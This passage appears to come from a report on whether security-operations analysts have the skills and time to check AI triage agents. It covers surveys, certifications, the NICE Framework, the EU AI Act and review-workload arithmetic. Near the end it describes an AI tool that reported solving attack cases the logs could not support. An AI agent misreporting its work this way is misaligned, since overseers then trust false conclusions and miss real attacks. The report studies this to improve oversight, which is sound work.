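Part of the demand comes from outside the security team. When other departments adopt generative AI, the security team has to work out where the data goes, how to protect it and whether to trust the results, according to ASIS's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*, an article on ISC2's 2024 study. This is useful experience for overseeing agents, but it mostly comes before anyone buys the product, while checking agents' verdicts on individual alerts is daily work after the purchase.

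Hiring managers seem less interested in AI skills than their staff expect. In ISC2's study, 27 percent of managers were prioritizing AI when hiring, while 44 percent of professionals believed it was in high demand. Employers have since listed AI skills in more job advertisements, which fits the professionals' view better. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, found AI skills in 28.5 percent of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries, up from 14.2 percent a year before. In the same analysis, the consortium also concluded that AI is making technical security jobs more strategic, according to Coker's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026). Advertisements are better evidence of demand than opinions because employers have made the request publicly, although they can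 easily add "AI" to a list of requirements.

SC Media also reports on a Cisco survey about junior candidates that asked specifically about AI agents. Employers most often struggled to find hands-on experience with agents (49 percent), followed closely by technical depth in cybersecurity (48 percent). Experience with agents is a poor measure of skill at checking them, because an analyst can spend a year using agents and accept whatever they write.

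The Crowley survey shows how SOCs use AI, not what their staff know. It found that 79 percent of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, 36 percent as part of a defined workflow and 43 percent without one. Crowley infers that most users work individually, without consistent validation of the output. That is plausible, but the answer he relies on mentions only the workflow. An analyst with no formal procedure might still check every result carefully, and a formal procedure might require only clicking "approve". The survey's category also includes machine learning tools, which have sorted alerts for years, and many of these are very different from an agent that runs its own investigation.

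Formal AI training is uncommon too. In the workforce study, 38 percent of organizations provided comprehensive AI security training, either to all staff or to the security team. SANS doesn't describe what the training contained, and much of it may have covered the risk of employees pasting confidential documents into chatbots.

### How far to believe the answers

The large industry surveys rely on people who chose to take part. ISC2's sample of 16,029 makes random error very small, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences in who decides to answer. Suppose that 42 percent of all teams had serious skill needs, and that people on those teams were twice as likely to fill in the survey as everyone else. The result would then be 59 percent, which is what ISC2 found. There is no evidence that the bias is this large, but the example shows that a moderate difference in willingness to answer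 could produce the published figure. The British samples are much better in this respect, because Ipsos weighted the answers from businesses, charities and public bodies to represent those populations.

Few of the respondents do alert triage. In SANS's workforce study, 72 percent of respondents worked in security leadership, 16 percent worked in HR or training leadership, and the rest did both jobs. In ISC2's study, about half were managers or executives, and only 5 percent held the title of security analyst. That 5 percent is about 800 people, more than all the respondents to Crowley's SOC survey, but the published results don't report their answers separately. Crowley's survey included 86 SOC analysts and 74 security administrators or analysts. On questions about triage, those 160 people's answers may be more useful than those of several thousand managers.

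None of the surveys tested respondents' skills. When SANS asked how organizations validate skills, 64 percent said they use certifications, and just under half said they carry out internal competency evaluations. So some managers who reported a moderate skills gap had presumably measured it, while others relied on impressions, which can err in either direction. A manager might exaggerate a gap to get a bigger training budget, while a team that has never faced a capable attacker may overestimate its skills. People also tend to rate their own abilities generously. BetaNews' *80 percent believe cybersecurity skills will be vital in AI environments* reports that two-thirds of the participants in ISC2's 2024 study were confident that their expertise would complement AI.

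The publishers' commercial interests matter here too. ISC2 (2025) counts more than 265,000 certified members and associates, and the SANS and GIAC report recommends certification as a way to prove skills when money and time are short. ISACA, another certification body, also surveys the industry, and its members discuss the workforce problems raised in its latest report in *Sizing up the State of Cyber* (2026). Employers who lack skills are customers for training, while those who lack staff can simply hire, so it suits ISC2 and SANS to emphasize skills over headcount, as both now do. That doesn't make them wrong, and ISC2's old headcount number was probably good for business too.

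UK government figures offer a partial check on the industry surveys, because the government sells neither courses nor exams, though it funds skills programs and has an interest in showing a need for them. The government survey also found skills gaps, so the problem isn't just a product of the industry surveys. But in the closest comparison its figure is lower, with 28 percent of cyber security firms reporting a technical skills gap, while 59 percent of ISC2's respondents reported critical or significant needs. The questions differ, and the British interviews date from 2024, whereas ISC2 asked in 2025 about a list of needs with AI at the top. Some of the difference is probably real and some comes from how each survey found and questioned its respondents, but it's hard to say how much.

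All of this evidence is also older than today's agents. When ISC2 ran its survey in mid-2025, only 28 percent of respondents had integrated AI tools into their operations, so many of those who said they needed AI skills were describing work they expected to do in the future.

### Skill at checking agents

The surveys measure opinions about three of the four shortages, and the UK government adds labor-market data on the number of people. None of these sources measures whether analysts can tell when an agent is wrong. SANS writes that junior work is moving toward "oversight, validation, and AI-augmented investigation", but its questions about AI cover policies, training, new job titles and time saved. Crowley's survey doesn't measure how many analysts can check AI output either.

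In ISC2's 2026 survey of professionals who use AI, 82 percent said it is very important to establish when to trust AI output, and 80 percent said the same about knowing when to override it. These answers show that respondents value the skills, but not whether they have them.

A better parallel comes from a British survey question unrelated to AI. Among organizations that outsource some of their security work, 23 percent of businesses and 40 percent of charities lacked confidence in judging whether the provider offered value for money. Like an analyst who oversees an agent, a customer of an outside SOC receives finished conclusions about work they did not do. Many of these organizations doubted they could judge value for money, which is easier than judging whether a closed alert was really harmless.

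The shortages that the surveys do cover still matter for checking AI agents. In the university SOC, analysts relied mostly on ordinary investigative skill and knowledge of the network to correct the Companion. If that case is typical, better investigation skills may help more with checking agents than the AI skills that 41 percent of ISC2's respondents want.

But one university is weak evidence, and a survey of opinions can't settle the question. A team that has never noticed its agent making a mistake has no reason to report that it lacks the skill to notice one. It might have an excellent agent or very poor reviewers, and its survey answers would be the same either way. A survey could distinguish the two cases by including a short test, such as an agent's report on one alert with a planted error and the raw logs to check it against. ISC2 and GIAC already write exams, so writing this test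 would be close to their usual work.

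## What certifications and curricula teach about AI agents

Certification bodies have added AI to their exams quickly, but most of the new material is about protecting AI systems or writing rules for them. CompTIA, ISACA and the Cloud Security Alliance have each published an outline of a new AI credential. The CompTIA and ISACA outlines include a little on human oversight, while the Cloud Security Alliance's lists no module on it. None of the three clearly requires candidates to find a mistake in an agent's work.

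Most of the organizations that SANS surveyed use certifications to validate skills, so a manager who needs someone to check an AI agent's verdicts may well start by looking for someone with a certification.

### Four aims of AI training

A course on "AI security" can prepare people for very different work. It may teach them to secure AI systems, for example against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email that a company's agent will read. It may teach them to use AI for security work, such as asking a chatbot to summarize an incident or building an agent that collects log entries. Training in governing AI covers policies, laws and who answers for each system. Supervising an agent means checking a particular verdict or action, and correcting or stopping it if it is wrong.

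Securing an agent and supervising it are overlapping aims. An engineer who gives a triage agent read-only access has secured the system and also limited the harm a bad decision can do. But the same engineer might not notice that the agent had searched the wrong hour of logs. To test supervision properly, an exam would have to ask candidates to review an agent's work and find the claim that the logs don't support.

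The table sorts five credentials by these aims. It uses the official SecAI+ exam objectives from CompTIA (2025), ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*, and the module list in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*. GIAC gives short descriptions of its certifications in AI platform security (GAIPS) and AI security automation (GASAE), which are weaker evidence of what an exam contains.

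| Credential | Securing AI systems | Using AI for security work | Governing AI | Supervising an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompTIA SecAI+ | 40% of the exam | 24% | 19% | No domain of its own; human oversight is a topic to explain, and auditing output for accuracy is a monitoring topic |
| ISACA AAISM | Most of the domain on technologies and controls (38%), part of the one on risk (31%) | One task, on reviewing and implementing AI security tools | The domain on governance (31%), part of the one on risk | One of 22 tasks |
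| Cloud Security Alliance TAISE | Four of ten modules | No module named for it | Two of ten modules | No module named for it |
| GIAC GAIPS | Main subject | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |
| GIAC GASAE | Not a stated aim | Main subject | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |

The remaining 17 percent of SecAI+ covers basic AI concepts, and the other four TAISE modules are introductory or general. Sorting ISACA's domains takes some judgment because managing an AI system's risk is partly technical and partly a matter of policy.

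### CompTIA SecAI+

CompTIA launched its SecAI+ certification for IT workers on February 17, 2026. The official exam page, *SecAI+*, recommends that candidates have three to four years in IT, at least two years of hands-on security work, and an earlier certificate such as Security+ or CySA+. The exam is therefore not intended for tier 1 analysts in their first job, although agents are taking over the triage work these analysts do.

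The phrase "human oversight" occurs once in the exam objectives. It is listed with human-in-the-loop and human validation under "human-centric AI design principles", within an objective about explaining why security matters throughout an AI system's life. CompTIA usually begins objectives for skills that candidates have to apply with "Given a scenario", but this one begins with "Explain". A candidate who knows why a person should review an agent's output could answer every question on it correctly without ever having done such a review.

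The objective on monitoring and auditing comes closer to supervision. It begins with a scenario, and its topics include auditing AI systems for accuracy and for hallucinations (statements that a model has made up). A question could require the candidate to pick out the finding in an agent's report that no log supports. It could also cover which logs to keep so that someone else can do the audit, and that kind of question is easier to write as multiple choice.

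Agents appear in two other places. Candidates learn to control what an agent can access, and they learn to use agents to automate security tasks, which is listed alongside tasks such as managing incident tickets. The same list includes "AI-assisted approvals" for changes to IT systems, where the AI helps a person approve a change. An analyst who oversees an agent instead has to approve what the AI has proposed.

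CompTIA's exam outline also includes overreliance, its closest topic to automation bias, but puts it in a list of attacks on AI systems. The same objective lists eight compensating controls, all technical, including least privilege, encryption and rate limits. Least privilege works well against "excessive agency", another item in the list of attacks, where an AI system can do more than its task requires. None of the eight would do much to help an analyst who has begun to accept wrong verdicts. CompTIA notes that its lists are not exhaustive, so the exam may cover more.

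The format of the SecAI+ exam limits what it can test. Candidates get at most 60 questions in 60 minutes, or about a minute each for a full set, while one serious alert took 10 to 20 minutes in the *SherAgent* study. Some questions are performance-based, meaning that the candidate carries out a task instead of choosing an answer. One of these could test a step in checking an agent, such as comparing an address in a report with an address in a log, but a complete investigation would take up a large part of the exam.

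Preparation for the exam could include more practice than the exam itself. CompTIA sells a course of 30 to 60 hours with labs in real and simulated environments. CompTIA's sample list of lab equipment includes chatbots, language models and several kinds of database, but no SIEM, where an analyst would look up the evidence behind an agent's claim. The list isn't exhaustive, and an instructor could build a good exercise from the "large data sets" it mentions.

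CompTIA bases its exams, including SecAI+, on workshops with experts and industry surveys of the skills that IT professionals need. More than 400 experts contributed to SecAI+, according to CompTIA's *Where AI and cybersecurity converge*. This process is a sensible way to find out what employers want, but the exams share the surveys' limits. Employers are unlikely to ask for an exam on finding an agent's mistakes if few of them have noticed their reviewers missing any.

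CompTIA expects to retire this version in early 2029, about three years after launch. Until then, it updates the questions but still bases them on the 2025 objectives.

### Other exams for practitioners

GIAC's AI exams have a more promising format because GIAC builds its new certifications around live labs and hands-on testing. A candidate could in principle be given a working SIEM, an agent's report and enough time to compare them. But the exams have other published aims. GAIPS is for people who audit and secure generative AI applications. A third certification, Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA), accompanies a SANS course on attack tools that use AI.

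Of these certifications, GASAE is the closest to SOC work. GIAC describes it as being for practitioners who apply automation and AI in attack, defense and cloud security, and its topics include automating incident response. Someone who builds an automated response has to test it and will learn a good deal about how it fails, which should help them check an agent's work. But testing a workflow before it goes live is different from judging an agent's verdicts on alerts late in a night shift. GIAC's description covers building and applying automation but doesn't list reviewing an agent's conclusions as a separate skill.

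SANS links its AI security courses to six GIAC certifications. It has also published a career framework with new job titles, including "AI SOC Orchestrator", which suggests a person who directs several agents in a SOC. The title may become a real occupation, but for now it reflects where SANS expects the work to go. An employer would still have to find out whether an applicant with that title can tell when an agent is wrong.

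ISC2 has instead added AI to its existing exams. In April 2026 it published guidance on where AI security concepts appear across all its certifications, as SiliconANGLE's *ISC2 brings AI security into the heart of cybersecurity certifications* (2026) reported. Many more people will meet the subject this way than through a specialist exam. ISC2 cited the growing need for professionals who can secure AI systems and manage the risks of using them. These security and governance aims are narrower than the view, common among its members, that trained people should validate what AI systems produce.

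Microsoft's exam for security operations analysts, SC-200, is the most directly tied to daily alert work because it covers investigating incidents in Microsoft's own security products. The 2025 skills outline included using Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to investigate incidents. This is a skill in using AI for security work, and an analyst can get better at getting answers from an assistant without getting better at spotting wrong ones. Knowing the products still helps with oversight, because an analyst who can run a search directly can check the assistant's results.

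### Credentials for managers and other specialists

ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is the only one of the three outlined credentials with a task devoted to human oversight. Task 20 of 22 is to "conduct risk-based human oversight of AI inputs/outputs", with attention to trust and safety, quality, explainability and robustness. "Conduct" is a stronger verb than CompTIA's "explain", and a reviewer of triage verdicts would care about quality and robustness.

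The exam is for security managers, however. ISACA describes it as building on CISM, its own certificate for managers, and CISSP, ISC2's certificate for experienced professionals. For a manager, risk-based oversight probably means deciding which outputs people should see. For example, a manager might send every closed alert involving an administrator's account to an analyst and have analysts check a 5 percent sample of the rest. Review by exception depends on choices like these, which a manager can make without reading a log. The published outline doesn't show whether candidates ever have to find a fault in an AI system's output.

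ISACA gives weights for the exam's three domains but not for the tasks, so it isn't possible to work out how much of the exam concerns oversight. If the 90 questions were spread evenly, each task would get about four. Some of the other tasks would also help a manager of AI agents, such as defining and monitoring security metrics for AI systems, which could include a catch rate, and setting up a process for containing and recovering from AI incidents.

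The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, developed the TAISE certificate with Northeastern University. It is for people responsible for AI adoption, governance, privacy, risk or technical security. It has no prerequisites, so a holder may never have investigated an alert. The two-hour exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, six from each of ten modules. The questions could include a short case with an error in it, but none of the modules has agents or human review in its title.

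Candidates need 80 percent to pass, or 48 correct answers. Unless the Alliance applies a minimum for each module that it doesn't mention, a candidate could pass despite getting all 12 questions wrong in the modules on AI security and safety and on ethics, transparency and explainability. Few people will have results that lopsided, but an employer who sees only a pass can't tell which subjects the holder is weak in. The same is true of SecAI+, which also has a single passing score.

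In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced a more specific upcoming track for security practitioners, TAISE Agentic, along with tracks for executives and high school students. The announcement doesn't include a syllabus, but the Alliance says it wants to cover agents' identities, permissions and behavior while they run, which is mostly the work of securing agents. The track could also teach practitioners to supervise an agent, though the Alliance doesn't commit to that in the announcement.

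The same announcement introduced a TAISE-Agent Certification, which is easy to confuse with TAISE Agentic. It certifies the AI agents themselves, using evaluations of their behavior and "agent trust profiles". A SOC that buys a certified agent would learn about the software but not about its own staff. A good certificate might reduce how much checking people need to do, as advocates of automated checks would like, but it couldn't easily cover local facts about the buyer's network.

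### The NICE Framework

Exams are one way to define what security workers should be able to do. In the United States, employers and course designers can also start from the NICE Framework, a shared vocabulary for security jobs that the standards agency NIST maintains. Its roughly 2,200 short statements each describe a task, a piece of knowledge or a skill. NIST combines them in two ways.

A work role lists the tasks in a kind of work and the knowledge and skills they require. The role closest to a SOC analyst is Defensive Cybersecurity. Its tasks include validating network alerts and distinguishing harmless from malicious activity, and its skills include analyzing log files. A competency area covers a subject, such as cryptography, and lists only knowledge and skills. It can therefore describe what people should know about AI without making it part of anyone's job.

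NIST has so far put AI mainly in one competency area, AI Security. It published only a description of the area in March 2024 and added the contents on December 3, 2025. According to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), the area has 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and seven of the skill statements for it, and took the other 52 from the framework's existing collection.

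The description NIST adopted is broader than the older one. Network Intelligence's *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a post by the founder of a security company, compares the two. The older version covered securing AI against attacks, containing it and reducing the threat from malicious use. The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, so that people get the benefits with less of the risk.

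The post also quotes the draft that NIST released for comment in June 2025, which included "skill in identifying possible mistakes or hallucinations in AI-generated outputs". This describes an overseer's skill more directly than any other statement in these exams or frameworks. It may well be in the final list, since the draft numbered at least seven new skills and the December release has exactly seven. But NIST evidently cut some statements, because the draft had at least 36 new knowledge statements and the release has 31. Even this skill covers only part of an overseer's work, since an agent that misses an attack may write a report in which every sentence is true.

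In a June 2025 NIST blog post, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads the NICE Framework, wrote that NICE would work with the community to add AI-related statements to relevant work roles. She mentioned cases where people use AI for security work, such as detecting network anomalies.

The next release did not do this for SOC analysts. NIST's April 28 announcement, *NICE Releases NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), lists a new work role in supply chain risk and new content on cryptography and on security in software development. The accompanying summary, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), mentions an update to AI Security, but that sentence repeats the wording of the December summary and no details follow, so it is probably a leftover.

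*NICE Framework v2.2.0*, an unofficial compilation of the framework's defensive roles, lists 205 statements for the Defensive Cybersecurity role (43 tasks, 38 skills and 124 pieces of knowledge). None mentions AI or agents. The closest is "knowledge of new and emerging technologies". The 106 statements for the Incident Response role don't mention AI either. In mid-2026, NIST's *NICE Framework* page still gave v2.2.0 as the current version.

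A job advertisement based on the Defensive Cybersecurity role will therefore list investigative work thoroughly but include nothing about checking an agent. If analysts catch an agent's mistakes mainly through ordinary investigation, as they did in the university SOC, the role already describes most of the skill they need, because it is built around validating alerts. Employers can also add statements from the AI Security area. But without a task that makes reviewing an agent's work part of the job, a manager may not set aside any hours for it.

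### University programs

ABET, a US body that accredits technical degrees, required accredited cybersecurity programs in the 2024–25 cycle to cover fundamental topics in eight areas: data, software, component, connection, system, human, organizational and societal security. A university could teach students to supervise agents under human or system security, and a good program may already do so. But ABET's criteria didn't require it, so an accredited degree from that period is no better evidence of a graduate's ability to check an agent than a SecAI+ certificate is.

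The most specific advice on teaching this skill comes from industry. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the AI Workforce Consortium, recommends that educators set up scenarios in which an agent is confidently wrong. The student would have to object in writing to someone senior, and the teacher would grade the reasoning and phrasing as well as the verdict. The report also suggests students practice setting limits for an agent, reviewing its output, escalating exceptions and documenting their decisions, all within a particular security function.

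This exercise is closer to real oversight than anything in the published exam outlines. Students have to find a fault and then act on it, and acting is often harder for a junior analyst than noticing the fault. Its weakness, as described, is that if the agent is wrong in every scenario, students will soon learn to always object. A teacher would need to include cases where the agent is right and mark students down for rejecting those, because a reviewer who objects to everything creates as much work as having no agent.

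The consortium's examples lag behind its advice. One of the five programs it describes is a paid 12-month apprenticeship at the University of the District of Columbia, run with Accenture and two other partners. Apprentices get 15 weeks of intensive technical training, then spend nine months on Accenture's delivery teams. This could be excellent preparation for checking an agent, because apprentices learn how the underlying work is done. However, the report's description of the program doesn't mention agents and presents it as a way to build technical depth.

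The other four are a hacking competition, a simulation that assesses critical thinking and teamwork, a contest to build AI products, and a guide for employers on developing human skills. None of the descriptions mentions reviewing an agent's work. The consortium says that its members supplied the examples and that they are neither a survey of the field nor an evaluation, so they don't show what most universities do.

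### What the EU AI Act requires

A law could push employers to train overseers even if certifiers and universities don't. Two provisions of the EU's AI Act look relevant, but neither does much to push a SOC to provide that training.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organizations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that the staff who operate them have sufficient AI literacy. These measures must account for what the staff already know and the setting in which they use the system. The duty began to apply in February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it covered a SOC in the EU that used a triage agent.

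Article 4 of the EU AI Act leaves the content of training to the employer. It doesn't prescribe a course or a test, and the European Commission's guidance says that organizations don't need a certificate to comply. Because the article refers to the setting in which AI is used, an employer could reasonably argue that analysts who oversee agents need practice in finding errors. Another could argue that a short presentation on hallucinations is enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the duty on organizations with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy, so employers who plan training around Article 4 should check the latest consolidated text of the Act.

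Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse outputs, and stop the systems. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover most of the conditions for meaningful oversight, though they are less specific about whether overseers have enough time.

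These rules apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and most alert-triage agents probably don't qualify. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include security operations. The nearest entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure. Under Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that investigates suspicious logins at an electricity company would therefore fall outside the category, even though a bad mistake could contribute to a power cut.

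The word "solely" leaves room for exceptions. An agent that also shuts down pumps to prevent dangerous pressure would have a purpose beyond cybersecurity. A tool for detecting insider threats might also fall under the list's separate entry on AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior, depending on what its provider intends it for. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't have the force of an article, so a court could draw the boundary differently.

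The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but the Commission's November 2025 proposal would postpone those for the listed uses to December 2027 at the latest. The date makes little difference to most SOCs because the rules wouldn't apply to their agents anyway. They could still use Articles 14 and 26 as a voluntary checklist, which would be more demanding than any of the published exam outlines.

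### What a pass shows

A pass in SecAI+ is reasonable evidence that someone knows how attackers target AI systems and which controls limit the damage. An AAISM holder should be able to set up a program for managing AI risk, and a TAISE holder should know the main concepts and frameworks. All of this is useful to a SOC that runs agents, especially for restricting permissions and configuring automated checks, the measures that Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues emphasize. The argument from ISC2 and SANS depends on analysts who can recognize a wrong verdict, and the new AI credentials offer little evidence of that ability.

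Even an exam with good fault-finding questions would leave some doubt about whether a candidate can oversee an agent on the job. A candidate asked "Which of these findings is unsupported?" knows that one of them is, but an analyst on shift doesn't know whether the next report contains an error, and may have read fifty sound ones since the last mistake. An industry-wide exam also can't test knowledge of one organization's network, and certified analysts may still lack the time to open the logs or the authority to overrule the agent.

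In their exam outlines and on their certification pages, CompTIA, ISACA and the Cloud Security Alliance cite no study of whether people who pass perform better on the job. A strong link would be good evidence of the exams' value, whatever the format of their questions. The outlines and pages describe what the credentials cover, how experts developed them and how they may help a career. They don't show whether certified analysts catch more of an agent's errors than uncertified ones do.

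The study would not be very expensive. Researchers would need about 356 reviewed errors in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent by the usual statistical standards. If each analyst reviewed a set of cases with ten seeded errors among many correct reports, that would take at least 36 certified and 36 uncertified analysts. In practice it would take more, because one analyst's ten results are not independent.

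Choosing comparable groups would be harder than finding enough people. CompTIA recommends at least two years of hands-on security work before the SecAI+ exam, so people who hold the certification might do better than other analysts because of their experience, even if they learned nothing from studying. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by testing people before and after they study for the exam and comparing them with others who have signed up but not yet started studying.

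## How much checking a team has time for

An analyst who can recognize a wrong verdict still needs time to look for it. In ISC2's May 2026 survey of 856 professionals who use AI, 65 percent said that over the past year they had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63 percent more time reviewing or validating AI output. There was no such trend in hands-on work, with 35 percent doing less of it, 32 percent doing more, and the rest reporting no change.

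These answers show whether validation work grew or shrank, but not by how much. Someone whose validation work grew from five minutes a week to ten counts the same as someone who now spends half of each day on it. Some increase was also inevitable, since anyone who started using AI recently had little output to validate a year ago. The respondents work across cybersecurity, and ISC2 doesn't report SOC analysts' answers separately.

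Even with more checking, teams may still check too little. Twenty-four percent of respondents said their employers often expect them to act on AI output without fully understanding where it came from, and another 40 percent said this happens sometimes.

Validation work and stress tend to go together. AI had increased work-related stress for 32 percent of respondents, and 74 percent of that group were spending more time on validation. Among the 48 percent whose stress had fallen, the figure was 57 percent. The gap was similar for decisions about when to trust AI, at 76 versus 57 percent. These are correlations between answers in a single survey. Checking may cause stress, an unreliable tool may cause both, or people under pressure may be more aware of the time checking takes. Since more than half of the less stressed group were also validating more, extra checking doesn't always make a job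 worse.

### The basic calculation

A team can estimate its workload with a simple formula:

daily review time = number of actions × share reviewed × minutes per review

Suppose a team has eight analysts, each with five usable hours a day after meetings, breaks and handovers. Together they have 8 × 5 × 60 = 2,400 minutes. If their agent takes 5,000 actions a day and they spend 30 seconds reviewing each one, they need 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 minutes. That is 100 minutes more than they have, even if they spend no time responding to incidents.

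Thirty seconds is enough to read a proposed command but rarely enough to open the logs behind it. At two minutes per action, the same review would take 10,000 minutes, more time than 33 analysts could supply. The example also assumes that all eight people work on the same day. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so a team of eight can't quite keep two analysts on duty at all times.

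### What real queues look like

Published figures are mostly for alerts rather than agents' actions. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of AI in security operations centers, found no standard benchmark for alert volume or analyst effort. Reported volumes ranged from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand.

Many recent figures come from companies that sell automation. Prophet Security, which sells an AI system for SOCs, has published two surveys. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) covers nearly 300 respondents, and *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) covers 250. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) describes a study that another vendor, Crogl, commissioned from the Ponemon Institute.

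| Source | Kind of figure | Alerts per day | Time or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai, 2025 | Vendor survey | 960 on average; 3,181 at the largest companies | 40% not investigated |
| Kohgadai, 2026 | Vendor survey | Median about 100; mean near 1,000 | 28% not investigated; median investigation near 45 minutes, mean about 75 |
| TechSpective on Ponemon | Vendor-commissioned survey | 4,330 on average | 37% investigated, by a staff of seven |
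| *SherAgent* | One company's live system | About 550 sent to the agent | 10 to 20 minutes each by hand, according to practitioners |
| Casoria and colleagues | Assumptions for a model | 1,000, of which 208 reach analysts | 10, 30 or 60 minutes, depending on severity |

The investigation times aren't comparable. In the Ponemon study, seven people investigate 37 percent of 4,330 daily alerts, or about 229 each. Even in an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves roughly two minutes per alert, while Kohgadai's respondents reported an average of 75 minutes. The two groups must mean different things by "investigate", and the Ponemon count may include alerts that analysts closed in bulk. Casoria and colleagues also note that most industry figures measure elapsed time, which includes waiting, instead of time spent working. The university study by Banstola and colleagues measured elapsed time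 too. Its median ticket took 11.5 minutes, including interruptions, from when it was loaded into the agent to when it was closed.

The gap between the median and the mean in the 2026 Prophet survey matters more for oversight. A few very large SOCs pull the mean up to nearly 1,000 alerts a day, but half of the organizations receive about 100 or fewer. If checking a verdict takes ten minutes, 100 verdicts take 1,000 minutes, which the illustrative team of eight could manage. So it isn't surprising that 57 percent of the roughly 100 respondents who already run AI said a person must review every verdict before an alert is closed. But a SOC with four analysts would have only 1,200 minutes and would spend most of the day checking 100 verdicts.

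A team with a large alert queue cannot review everything. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. The paper uses this figure to argue for AI, but it is an equally good argument against having people check everything, because a team that spent ten minutes verifying each of an agent's 4,500 daily verdicts would need just as many analysts.

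### Checking a sample

A team that can't review every action can review a share of them. Assume that 0.1 percent of the 5,000 actions in the example are wrong, or five a day, and that reviewers catch half of the errors in the actions they review. The team reviews a random 10 percent, or 500 actions, in 250 minutes.

errors found per day = 5 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.25

Each error has a 5 percent chance of being both sampled and noticed, so the team has about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of missing all five and about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one. On average the team finds one error every four days, during which the agent makes 20. Even if reviewers noticed every error in the sample, the team would find only one every two days.

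Selecting which actions to check by risk can change this a great deal, because the team can spend the same 250 minutes on actions that are more likely to be wrong.

| Which actions the team reviews | Errors among them | Errors found per day | Chance of finding any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 0.5 on average | 0.25 | 23% |
| 500 chosen by a rule that picks up four of the five errors | 4 | 2 | 94% |
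| 500 chosen by a rule that picks up one of the five | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 500 chosen by a rule that picks up none | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All 5,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 97% |

A good rule for choosing which actions to review achieves nearly as much as full review in a tenth of the time, but a bad rule does worse than picking actions at random. The team wouldn't notice, because its reviewers would keep finding nothing wrong. This could easily happen if the rule looked for destructive actions and the errors were wrongly closed alerts. The team therefore needs to spend some of its time reviewing a random sample of the actions the rule did not pick.

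Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often dismiss attacks after searches that return nothing, so a useful rule could be to have a person check every dismissal that follows an empty search. Software can identify these dismissals from the agent's log and send them to the reviewer. The added work would depend on how many harmless alerts also produce empty searches.

At the internet company in *SherAgent*, staff checked ten randomly chosen investigations by the agent each day. They checked 980 in total, just under 2 percent of the 53,849 alerts the agent processed, and judged that it had correctly traced the attack to its starting point in more than 96 percent of them. That means at most 39 of the sampled investigations failed. If the rest were similar, the agent could have failed on up to about 2,150 alerts, nearly all of which nobody sampled. The checks therefore corrected very few of the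 agent's mistakes. Reviewers could not have repaired many of the mistakes anyway, because the most common cause of wrong results was that the company had already deleted the old logs.

The assumed error rate of 0.1 percent may also be far too low for whole verdicts. On *SIR-Bench*, an agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases, so about one verdict in eight was wrong. A benchmark contains a much higher share of attacks than a live queue, so the live error rate will differ. But even if an agent wrongly flagged only 10 percent of 1,000 harmless alerts a day, analysts would have 100 false alarms to clear. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 minutes a day, not counting time spent checking closed alerts for missed attacks.

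### One report instead of many steps

A team can also review fewer items by reading each investigation's finished report instead of checking every step. Suppose the 5,000 actions belong to 200 investigations of 25 steps each. Reading each report for five minutes takes 1,000 minutes, compared with 2,500 for reviewing every step. This saves less time when investigations are shorter. The older AI tool at the internet company averaged 13 searches per case. At 13 steps per investigation, the same 5,000 actions would produce about 385 reports and take 1,923 minutes to review, and at ten steps, reading the reports would take as long as reviewing every step.

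A report can also be easier to judge than a single action. A log search looks harmless even if it was the wrong one to run, but a reader of the whole report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

But the reviewer comes in too late to prevent any step, and sees only what the agent included. At the internet company, the older tool reported a much higher success rate than the 64.7 percent that a manual audit found. The researchers then picked 25 cases that the tool had reported as solved but that nobody could have solved from the available logs. When they ran the tool on these cases three more times, it reported success on 22, 18 and 17 of them. This shows that an agent can write a complete report on an attack when the evidence for it is missing, though it doesn't measure the tool's usual failure rate, because the researchers chose cases on which it had already failed.

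The agent's report needs to include how many records each search returned, not just a list of the searches. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but in four of the five designs, the searches before a dismissal returned fewer records. A reviewer who only counted searches would think the two investigations were equally thorough.

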